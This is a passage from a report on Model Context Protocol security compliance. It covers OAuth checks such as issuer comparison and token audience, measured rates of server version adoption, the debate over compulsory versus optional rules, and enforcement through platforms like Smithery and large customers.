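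| Rule | Who must follow it | Who can enforce it during normal use |
|---|---|---|
| Use PKCE | Client application | Authorization server, by refusing sign-ins without it |
| Make the headers match the body | Client application | Tool server, by rejecting the request |
| Compare the issuer | Client application | Nobody else |
| Reject tokens meant for another server | Tool server | Nobody else |
| Ask the user before a sensitive call | Client application | Nobody else |

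Testers can check compliance with the issuer and token rules by staging an attack, but a user's other programs can't do this before every connection. Someone also has to enforce the rules that are enforceable, and Zhou and colleagues found at least one flaw in every OAuth server they tested.

### How quickly servers adopt new versions

The best data on adoption comes from Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*. They drew 1,000 remote servers at random from the official registry. On 24 October and again on 24 November 2026, they sent each server one request in the July 2026 style and one old-style handshake, both without credentials.

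| Server's response | October | November |
|---|---|---|
| Old style only | 499 | 400 |
| Both styles | 98 | 123 |
| New style only | 29 | 26 |
| Asked for credentials | 292 | 275 |
| Unreachable | 40 | 119 |
| Other | 42 | 57 |

Among servers that revealed which style they supported, the share that answered only in the old style fell from 80% to 73% (400 of 549). This was partly because some old servers stopped answering, 46 of them due to connection failures at one hosting service.

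Progress was slower among the servers that stayed visible. Of the 422 that answered only the old way in October, 27 (6.4%) had added the new style by November, and 16 of those 27 were under one web domain. Seventeen of the 27 may have supported the new style already, because they had asked for credentials when they received the new-style request in October. Excluding all servers that responded to that request by asking for credentials, the figure is 10 of 386, or 2.6%.

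If these monthly rates continued, half of the old-style servers would add the new version in 10 to 26 months. This is a rough guess from a single month of data. The maintainers plan to publish at least one more version in that time.

Many servers are more than one version behind. In November, 523 servers accepted the old handshake, and 120 of them (23%) chose a version from March 2025 or earlier. Those versions predate the rule about rejecting tokens meant for another server.

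The sample gives an abandoned experiment the same weight as a server with a million users, although popular servers probably update sooner. It also can't show the versions of the 275 servers that asked for credentials, where authorization rules matter most. Wang and colleagues measured only which messages a server answers, so a server that supports the new style may still not follow the new security rules.

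Client applications may be slow to adopt changes too. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only 95 of 341 clients supported the newer way of connecting to remote servers in August 2025, about five months after it entered the specification.

### Compulsory rules or wide compatibility

Yang, Bai and Lu (2026), in *Compatibility at a Cost*, counted 275 rules in the June 2025 version of MCP. Only 59 (21.5%) were compulsory for everyone, while 78 were compulsory under certain conditions and 138 were recommendations or options. The researchers argue that this flexibility leads developers of software kits to leave out protections. They found 1,270 cases of rules missing from ten official kits, though about 14% of such findings were false alarms.

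The figure of 21.5% understates how strict MCP is because it leaves out conditional rules. A rule that applies only to remote servers, for example, still binds every remote server. With conditional rules included, 137 of the 275 rules, or about half, are compulsory wherever they apply.

Making more rules compulsory would not always help. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the TypeScript kit tells client applications when a server's tools change, but the Python kit doesn't, because the protocol only recommends this notice. Requiring the notice would help applications keep up with honest servers, but a malicious server could decline to send it, so applications would still have to compare new tool descriptions with the old ones themselves.

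Strict rules also cut users off from servers. A client application that refused all older versions would lose 73% of the servers whose version Wang and colleagues could see. Some users would switch to a less careful application, or paste a long-lived key into a command-line tool, and might end up less safe. Wang and colleagues recommend that applications that need to reach many servers keep supporting the old handshake.

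That recommendation concerns how programs connect and doesn't require weaker security, since an application can use the old handshake and still compare the issuer. The case for a compulsory rule is therefore strongest where a missing check exposes other people's data and adding the check wouldn't break connections to older products. The issuer comparison nearly meets this standard, because an application can make it whenever the authorization server supplies an issuer. Requiring a token for every tool server wouldn't meet it, because a local server that formats text for one person doesn't need a token.

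### Compliance as a condition of access

Companies that control access can impose requirements that the protocol's maintainers can't. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) compared servers hosted by Smithery, a platform that also runs a directory, with servers hosted elsewhere. None of the Smithery servers allowed access without authentication, compared with 35% of the others. Smithery puts a shared sign-in system in front of every server it hosts, so individual developers don't have to build one. The sample included only seven open servers, but the shared system is a plausible explanation for the difference because Smithery applies the rule itself.

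Companies that run tool servers can also set conditions for client applications, as Figma and GitHub already do. Either company could add a security test to its requirements. This would pressure application developers, but it could favour large companies that can afford repeated reviews.

Large customers have similar power. An employer can refuse to buy an application that fails the issuer check, or require a top-tier software kit in its contracts. The NSA's guidance could be a starting point for such contracts, particularly among defence suppliers, who are part of its audience. But the guidance is advice and doesn't itself prevent anyone from selling or using a product.

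### Data that would settle the question

Wang and colleagues plan to contact the same servers again around 24 December 2026. That will improve the estimate of how fast servers adopt the new style, but it won't show whether they follow its security rules. A better study would measure these things:

- the share of tool calls, rather than listed servers, that use each version
- the share of popular client applications that stop when testers return a code with the wrong issuer
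- the share of popular tool servers, tested with permission and valid accounts, that reject a token meant for another server
- how these shares change after a platform or large customer makes the checks a condition of access

The researchers could repeat the tests when the twelve-month period for deprecated features ends in July 2027. If nearly all popular applications and servers passed, including those that faced no outside requirement, published rules and good software kits would probably be enough for most users. If products passed mainly where a platform or customer demanded compliance, the specification would still be useful as a common list of checks, but someone else would have to enforce it.
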